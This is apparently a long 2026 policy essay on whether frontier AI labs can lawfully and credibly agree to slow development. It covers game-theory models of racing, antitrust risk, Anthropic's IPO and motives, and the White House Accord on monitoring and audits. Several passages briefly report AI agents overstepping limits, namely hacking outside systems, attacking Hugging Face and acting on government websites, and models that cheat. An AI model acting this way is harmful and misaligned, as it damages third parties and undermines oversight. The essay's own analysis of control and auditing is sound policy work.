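Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the labs' situation in July. It can arise even if neither company is greedy or careless. Amodei and Altman can both sincerely want everyone to slow down, and say so publicly, without changing any number in the table. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says the 2023 letter failed to bring about a pause because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

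Felstead also cites *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell and colleagues, which calls the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem and looks for conditions that make cooperation more likely. Apart from trust, these conditions all change the numbers in the table. Companies will cooperate more readily if they gain more by pacing together, lose less when a rival cheats, gain less by cheating, or suffer more when everyone races.

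Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some ability *c* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

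Surprisingly, the danger in the model also grows when the teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. By this logic, the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December could make a close race riskier. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Companies that had agreed on a limit would need figures like these to check that it was being kept, so sharing them is easier to defend once a limit exists.

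### Penalties and trust

An outside authority could change the result by penalizing any company it catches racing. A penalty of 2 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival paces, a company gets 4 − 2 = 2 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 − 2 = −1 by racing and 0 by pacing.

This assumes that the authority always catches a racer. If it does so with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*, and pacing is better only when *q* is above one half. Embedded evaluators matter to the second step of the plan because they could raise *q*. A heavier penalty can also make up for poor detection. With a penalty of 10, pacing is better whenever *q* is above one tenth.

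Rivals can also punish each other without an authority, because they expect to build many models. Suppose B responds to a single betrayal by racing in every later generation. If A cheats, it gets 4 once and then 1 each time, instead of 3 every time. If A values each generation *δ* times as much as the one before, keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) and cheating is worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). A does at least as well by keeping the deal when *δ* is at least one third.

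A patient company would easily pass that test. But a lab that expects recursive self-improvement may think that whoever leads at the right moment will lead for good, and so may not fear retaliation a generation later.

The danger might also discourage cheating, because a company that races alone may lose control of its own model and suffer along with everyone else. Suppose this lowers the lone racer's score from 4 to 2.5. Pacing together is worth 3, so neither company gains by cheating a partner who keeps the deal. A company that expects its rival to race will still race, because 1 is better than 0. Each company's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so an agreement that both trust can be enough to keep them pacing, even without a penalty.

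Each would need to trust the other a fair amount. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so pacing is better only if *p* is above two thirds.

Whether a company expects a payoff of 4 or 2.5 from racing alone depends largely on what its leaders believe about the danger. Someone who agrees with Jensen Huang that the risk of catastrophe by 2030 is zero will expect 4. Musk argues for building AI before his rivals do, so he seems to accept the danger and expect them to keep racing. Someone who reasons this way might slow down if he had good evidence that the others were slowing down too.

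Customers and investors could also make racing less attractive. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to ABC News that people judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by punctuality and how long it has been since the last crash. Airlines compete hard, but a crash is so expensive that they have good reason not to cut safety to compete. AI companies have less to lose now because much of the harm from a runaway agent falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

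### A company outside the deal

Now add a third company, C, which has signed nothing and races whatever the others do. It takes customers from A and B and exposes both companies to the danger it creates. Suppose this halves A and B's scores for pacing together, from 3 to 1.5, and leaves their other scores unchanged.

Trust is no longer enough to keep A and B in the deal. Even in the version with shared danger, a member that breaks the deal gets 2.5, which is more than the 1.5 it now gets by keeping it. The penalty of 2 would still work, because it reduces that 2.5 to 0.5. But pacing now gives each member only 0.5 more than an open race, down from 2. If C were strong enough to push the 1.5 below the 1 that each gets in an open race, A and B would do better not to sign.

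An agreement to slow down is more likely to survive if a few weak companies stay out than if one strong company does. A company that is far behind, or that improves mainly by copying the leaders, weakens the agreement only a little. Meta has not joined the call, and the second step of Amodei's plan does not cover Chinese companies.

### Anthropic's view of pausing alone

By June 2026, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab would mostly change which company leads. It also warned that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could make everyone less safe. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted rules about what would start and end such a pause and who would decide.

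That is the position of a company in the shared-danger version of the game, where each company will slow down if it can trust the others to do the same. But in November Anthropic postponed a pretraining run without waiting for its rivals.

The two positions can be reconciled. In June, Anthropic argued against stopping alone as a way to give the world more time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay was worth two or three days, which does very little for that purpose. But safer weights and a better-aligned model benefit Anthropic whatever its rivals do. The delay also set Anthropic back less than a complete stop would have, because its smaller-scale research continued.

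Still, the delay makes the June argument less useful as a general excuse. If a leading company can hold back a training run for six weeks, competition rules out only longer delays, and nobody knows what the limit is. OpenAI's two training pauses also support this conclusion. Small delays like these could help build trust if rivals could check them.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by explaining their motives. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too, and Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form,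 an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would make a similar argument if they said competition in their industry was too dangerous.

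Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of being wrong. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

The risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. Alaga and Schuett described several versions of their *Coordinated pausing* scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. The table is based on Felstead's assessment of each version.

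| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low | The companies have not agreed on anything |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate | The companies have no contract with one another, but one company's failed test stops another's work |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High | A court could treat the agreement as a limit on output |
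| A law requires companies to stop at set thresholds | Largely removed | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The terms that would make a pause effective also make it legally risky. A company would want its rivals to commit to the pause, report failed tests, prove that they had stopped and face consequences for cheating. If the companies put those terms in writing, a plaintiff could easily prove that an agreement existed.

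Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by watching one another and making no promises. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court said that firms do not break the law merely by adjusting to what their competitors do. OpenAI could therefore probably slow down legally in response to seeing Anthropic slow down. But without a promise or an inspection, either company would struggle to become two-thirds sure that the other would slow down.

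Common safety standards, the other half of Amodei's second step, carry less legal risk than limits on the rate of progress. Companies can still compete under a rule that nobody releases a model without certain safeguards, whereas a shared cap on research computing power looks much more like a limit on output. If companies have to make the agreement themselves, Amodei's capability thresholds are therefore probably safer legally than caps, even though caps are easier to check. Lawfare has noted that the legal position of joint safety work is less certain when companies need access to one another's unreleased models or private research.

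### The September lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

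*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between the labs or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs take this as a sign that he knew the talks were legally risky. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway.

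The evidence of an agreement looks weak, because nobody named a limit. The plaintiffs' most useful evidence may be a 15 September statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, and OpenAI has kept releasing new models.

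Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from going further. To make pacing work, they would have to agree on a measurable limit, and that agreement would give the plaintiffs the evidence they now lack.

### Review letters, guidance and exemptions

A company that wants reassurance can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, gives similar advisory opinions. Requesting either would be a useful test of how much cooperation the government will accept. But a letter does not stop consumers or states from suing, so it would not have prevented the September case.

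The agencies could also publish general guidance. Earlier in 2026 they asked the public for views on collaborations between competitors, and Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when courts should judge a pausing arrangement by the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wants the agencies to presume that joint AI research ventures help competition if the partners limit them to activities such as research, testing and validation. That would help companies that want to study alignment together, but it would do much less for those that want to agree on a slower pace, because they would be restricting the research each does on its own.

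An exemption passed by Congress would give more protection, since it could also block private lawsuits. Congress would have to define it carefully, because an exemption for conversations about safety might let companies compare test results and discuss standards without reducing the legal risk of a binding limit on progress. The idea predates Amodei's essay. Earlier in 2026, senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

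*AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a survey of experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Most respondents opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The survey is small and anonymous, so it is only a rough guide to expert opinion. One respondent thought a technical standards body might be able to handle safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

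One respondent disputed the idea that existing law can balance safety against lost competition, because the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids courts to do this and antitrust agencies have no expertise in judging AI risks. The respondent preferred agency guidance to legislation because it is easier to change. That flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but guidance that agencies can withdraw at any time is a poor basis for a long agreement.

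Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is more optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. This is probably true of shared research and standards, but it is less clearly true of an agreement to limit how fast companies develop AI.

Officials gave the companies little encouragement. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought regulation would keep out new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson gave a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Still, a company would have reason to doubt that his agency would approve its plan.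 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption, Huamani reported.

Accounts also differ on how broad the requested exemption is. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Companies could more easily abuse a broad exemption by using it to delay products for commercial reasons.

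Distrust of the companies extends beyond Republicans. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, though they accept that safety talks could proceed under a suitable structure.

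Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that makes frontier developers stop when their models cross set capability thresholds, but in June he thought it the least likely in the near term. By November, Amodei was asking Congress for a similar law. Such a law could supply the penalty needed in the two-company game and, unlike a waiver, would also bind American companies that had never agreed to slow down.

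## Does the call serve the companies that made it?

A law covering every frontier company would hold Anthropic's competitors to terms that Anthropic had helped write, so critics have asked what the company stands to gain. Some accuse Amodei of wanting rules that only the leading companies can afford. Others think he was preparing the market for a share sale, or that a slowdown would help the labs make money from their existing models. Some object to AI companies designing their own rules at all, however sincere the companies are.

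### Rules that only the leaders can afford

On the day the essay was published, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and to give Anthropic "enormous technological and economic power", as Berkowitz reported. The same day, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

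Trent explains how such a law could have the effect that Palihapitiya fears. Audits, incident-reporting deadlines and approval before release all require lawyers, staff and government contacts, which Anthropic has and a start-up lacks. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the company would pay little extra. Pesce argues in *A Crowded Frontier* that the labs would gain even more, because a law that lets only vetted companies offer the most capable models has in effect "deputised" them. Open models could not qualify, since nobody takes responsibility or carries liability for a freely downloadable model.

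Compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. Legislators can exempt them, and Trent himself notes that New York's law and similar bills use thresholds such as a $100 million training run, which few start-ups could afford. But the exemption may not last, because better algorithms let labs train frontier models with less computing power. A regulator who wanted to cover the next models might have to lower the threshold, which would bring smaller companies under the law.

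The harm to open models is harder to avoid. A law that made developers monitor and recall dangerous models would in practice forbid them to publish the weights of the most capable ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from that whether or not Amodei intended it. But the difference in safety between open and closed models is real. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who have no models to sell, want stricter rules than Amodei does.

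Anthropic's warnings have also hurt the company. Trent relays a jibe by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that the fear-mongering had finally paid off when Anthropic's own models came under export controls. LeCun meant it as criticism, but a company whose warnings bring restrictions on its own products is not obviously profiting from them.

A slowdown might also protect the leaders by keeping rivals from passing them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the August lull to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers line up behind a safety car and may not overtake. But the cars behind also close the gap to the leader. A limit on capabilities would narrow the gap between AI companies too, because the leaders would wait at the limit while everyone else approached it.

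It isn't clear that Anthropic was leading. Karpf wrote in September that it was winning, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra nine days before the essay. A critic can say that a leader wants to keep its place, or that a struggling company wants time to recover. If critics accept either explanation, they can accuse any company that asks for a slowdown of self-interest, so Amodei's call is little evidence that the accusation is true.

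### The stock-market listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator. This is the usual first step towards an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which included its offer to slow down if rivals verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* highlights that timing. Anthropic had begun the listing process more than three months before Amodei called for pacing.

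The full S-1 filing became public on 26 October, six weeks after the essay. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Trading began the next day, and Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) describes the IPO as the biggest ever. Based on the share numbers Anthropic (2026) published, the company raised about $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold about $2 billion worth of shares.

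OpenAI had also filed to go public by June, but its listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Altman therefore also had his company's share sale to consider when he agreed with Amodei.

One suspicion is that the warning gave Anthropic legal protection. Investors can sue a company that sold them shares without disclosing a known serious risk that later came true. Two days before the essay, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers on the two listings would word the danger of ending civilisation. The State of AI, a website, points out that talk of existential risk had had few downsides for Anthropic for five years and had helped set it apart from other labs. In a prospectus, the same words become a legal statement of what managers believe could go wrong.

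This explains the filing better than it explains the essay. Anthropic could have disclosed the danger to investors without asking the industry to slow down. American law also restricts what a company may say to build interest in its shares before the sale, so Anthropic's lawyers might well have preferred Amodei to keep quiet.

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also told investors that it could lose sight of its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its safety research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. She highlights Anthropic's admission that its success depends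 largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may then advance faster than its safety measures.

Mills calls Anthropic's filing unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They are judging it by different standards. Ordinary companies don't warn their shareholders about the end of humanity, but Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of it between 10% and 25%, which a reader of the filing would not guess.

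Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of pacing must be industry-wide. He also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei had asked everyone to slow that same process in September. The filing and Amodei's call are compatible, since a company may depend on a race and still prefer that everyone run it more slowly. But an investor could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

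Trent thinks the warnings work as advertising, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. Amodei mixed some warning into his pitch to investors. In a promotional video, he spoke of "an age of miracles" and said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business. The share price is weak evidence for or against Trent's view, because Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, and growth like that attracts investors without warnings of catastrophe. Warning that AI models cheat and break into computers is also an unlikely way to sell software to a bank or hospital.

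Others suspect that pacing was meant to calm investors about costs. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, observes that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If every lab slowed down, investors could hope for lower costs. However, Anthropic has already committed roughly $800 billion to computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and Mills reports that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Pacing might reduce future commitments, but Anthropic still has to pay for the ones it has already made.

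Karpf's simplest point is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic probably could have waited, since Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the sale. Going public was also bad for safety. Mills expects public investors to press the company to build better models than its competitors, and staff can now see every day how a delay affects the value of their shares.

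Delaying the listing would not by itself have made any model safer, though. Mowshowitz explains that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, so outside shareholders can complain about a slowdown but would struggle to prevent one. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, a claim the listing supports fairly well.

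### Thompson's overhangs

Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that models have improved so fast that gaps have opened up around them. He calls these gaps overhangs and says they cause several problems for the frontier labs. Slower improvement would shrink them. He believes that concern for safety motivates the call, but that the call also happens to be useful to the companies.

Thompson uses "overhang" to mean that rapid progress has already gotten ahead of something else, which a slowdown would allow to catch up. This is almost the reverse of the overhang that worries Larsen and his colleagues, which builds up during a slowdown.

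Thompson starts with the capability overhang, which usually means the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. Much of his discussion concerns harnesses, software such as Anthropic's Claude Code that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Six months earlier, he had argued that agents work best when one company builds both the model and the harness, which would make Anthropic and OpenAI more profitable than people expected. He has since wavered. He managed to build a harness himself, with difficulty, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella told him that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would use a single harness with models from several companies.

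Some evidence suggests that customers don't need the best models for most of their work. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) reports about six weeks of data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to about 400 models. Roughly 80% of the volume went to models that charge less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models that charge $5 or more. These are shares of volume, not revenue. If the cheaper group charged 20 cents on average, the expensive group would earn at least as much from input tokens. Large companies also often buy directly from the labs, so the developers who use OpenRouter may be unusually price-conscious.

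Amodei conceded part of Thompson's point at Dreamforce when he said people get only a small part of the value existing AI could provide. A lab that believes this has a commercial reason to welcome time to build products and teach customers to use them.

But slower progress also has a commercial cost. If customers can put any model into the same harness, a lab's main advantage is having a better model, and that advantage shrinks if cheaper models catch up. In the Microsoft example, Anthropic therefore has a reason to speed up as well as a reason to slow down.

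It also matters whether a lab slows down alone. In June, Dean Ball argued that labs recover a significant part of their training costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was complaining about delays to a finished model, which use up part of that time. Suppose a model would lead for four months. It would lead for three if its developer alone held it back for a month, but for five if it came out on time and every lab's next model arrived a month later.

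If Thompson is right, the labs have a good commercial reason to want everyone to pace development, but each has little reason to start alone. Mowshowitz found a similar position in Anthropic's filing.

### Who should write the rules

Karpf and Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, would rather rely on regulators than on the companies' plans. Karpf reports Khan as saying that the FTC could already be much more aggressive in enforcing the law and holding the industry liable for the harm its products cause. Karpf thinks AI companies would "slow themselves down" to avoid ruinous fines if they had to pay when their products hacked websites.

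This has advantages over Amodei's plan. It doesn't require anyone to define a safe speed, rivals to trust one another, or companies to get an exemption from antitrust law. It would also have suited the Hugging Face attack, because the victim and the company responsible were easy to identify.

Liability works much less well for the disasters that Amodei fears most. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, further harm does not increase the threat of damages. Liability also applies only after the harm is done. For both reasons, it would be useful alongside pre-release testing but a poor substitute for it.

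Amodei has asked for compulsory rules, and Anthropic has backed laws in several states. Even Trent, a critic, lists California bills on auditors among them. The company's record on liability is mixed. In 2024, when California was considering the safety bill SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to limit enforcement that could begin before any harm occurred and to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. This supported a form of liability, but it also removed penalties that the company might have faced sooner.

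The charge of self-regulation is therefore stronger as a complaint about companies' influence on the law. According to Trent, Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and a company can shape a law by supporting it. Legislators need Anthropic's technical knowledge, but they can get some of it from evaluators and academics who own no shares in the company.

### Self-interest and sincere concern

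Amodei's motives do not settle whether his claims are true. The attack on Hugging Face happened, and METR would have measured the same faster progress if he owned no shares. His interests matter more where the public has to rely on his judgement, as with the botnet forecast or the value of an extra year or two. They matter most in the details of a law, where a small change in a threshold could be worth billions to one company.

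There is good evidence that people at Anthropic believe what they say. Coxon, Hubinger and Benton all gave their warnings before Amodei published his, and Coxon had no Anthropic shares. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, Jack Clark, who helped write *When AI builds itself*, explained why OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Parekh relays a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their best internal models are safe to release, and that some question whether to train new ones at all.

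Anthropic has also accepted large losses for a different principle. Nolan recounts that it refused to allow the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

But people can sincerely believe what is convenient for them. Thompson argued in June that Anthropic's genuine belief in its safety mission gave it licence to pursue goals that suited its business. The company's actions when safety and profit conflicted are therefore more useful evidence than its sincerity.

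| Observation | Better explained by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pledge in February not to train stronger models without adequate safeguards | Self-interest | The pledge could have stopped it while rivals carried on |
| The listing went ahead | Self-interest, weakly | Anthropic had the cash to wait, but waiting would not have made a model safer |
| The training delay came 12 days after Anthropic priced its shares | Self-interest, weakly | Investors had already agreed to buy, though existing shareholders still held most of the company |
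| Anthropic delayed a training run alone | Concern | No rival had promised to match it |
| Staff privately fear their own unreleased models | Concern | The fear serves no sales purpose, though it tells us less about the executives |
| Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators | Either | They cost little and make its other promises more believable |
| Amodei asked for a law that could block unsafe models | Either | It could stop Anthropic's own models, but would burden smaller companies more |

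Anthropic can defend the change it made in February. Memorandum explains that under the new policy, Anthropic will pause only if it leads the frontier and there is a material risk of catastrophe. A pause by a company that is behind would gain the world little time, so a sincere person could prefer the new rule. But the new rule is much harder to trigger than the old one, and it spares Anthropic from having to stop when a rival is ahead.

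The record is consistent with a company that is sincerely worried, makes modest sacrifices on its own, and accepts large ones only if its rivals do too. Critics are entitled to find that inadequate, but it is different from a marketing campaign.

January will be a better test. Amodei has said he could extend the training delay if safety work has not progressed enough. If OpenAI or Google has a clearly better model by then and Anthropic waits anyway, self-interest will be a poor explanation.

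## The United States government's response

President Trump rejected the call within two days. At his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called people who wanted to slow it down a negative force, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He went further on social media on Monday 14 September, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang during a podcast interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

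Trump's main argument in the posts was that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Critics such as Palihapitiya suspect that regulation would instead make Anthropic richer. Either could happen, since harsh rules might ruin a lab and mild ones might protect it from start-ups. But Amodei's September essay proposed no specific limit that could have bankrupted any company.

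Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Trump was therefore willing to have the government restrict AI, but he opposed general rules about when it should.

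### The White House Accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after those posts, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for his AI company and Huang for Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so despite its title the accord is about today's frontier models, not only AI that far exceeds human ability.

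The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
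2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, how much computing power it may use for research, or when it may start a training run.

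The accord could still do some good. A team responsible for checking OpenAI's monitoring might have noticed that the monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to dismiss such warnings if the safety teams reported to the board.

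The accord is much weaker on outside evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and receive a favourable report. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards, but her concern has a precedent in Enron's auditor, which had much the same conflict of interest as a firm assessing controls it helped design.

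Referring to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." That description is generous, because an auditor who visited once a year and read selected documents could apparently satisfy the third layer without anything like an employee's access.

The accord creates no legal requirements, and signatories face no penalty for ignoring it. However, a signatory that falsely tells customers or investors it has complied could be breaking ordinary laws against deception. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

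The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. This vague wording let the signatories and the White House read the accord in opposite ways. According to Basu, Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This gives Amodei part of what he wanted in September, when he asked the government to mediate talks between the labs. The meetings carry little antitrust risk as long as they stick to safety practices, but a president's encouragement does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies for propping up petrol prices, even though they claimed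 that federal officials had approved.

### What changed in two weeks

Trump's view of regulation barely changed between the posts and the accord. On the day of the signing, he promised not to "stifle" AI, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

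OpenAI's disclosure about its agents on US government websites came four days before the signing. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Mascellino links the hacking clause to earlier disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. AI had also become a political liability, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing. Trump did not say he had changed his mind. He presented the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself, and compared it to a constitution.

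Trump could also sign without giving up his argument about China, because the parts of the safety agenda he accepted (monitoring, audits and board committees) need not slow a company down.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that a White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding".

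| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls |
| January 2027 | Begin board reviews |

Stan (2026) gives the January date for board reviews in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. According to the Chinese financial site 中财网, the companies will also publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year.

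The sequence is a little odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check them against. An auditor could usefully advise on the standards in the meantime. But an auditor that helps write the standards and then judges whether the company meets them has the conflict of interest that Desai describes.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. They can meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract. Anthropic could presumably name Accenture, which already evaluates its models. The deadline will mean more if each company discloses which auditor it has hired and what that auditor may examine.

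### Amodei's five principles for a law

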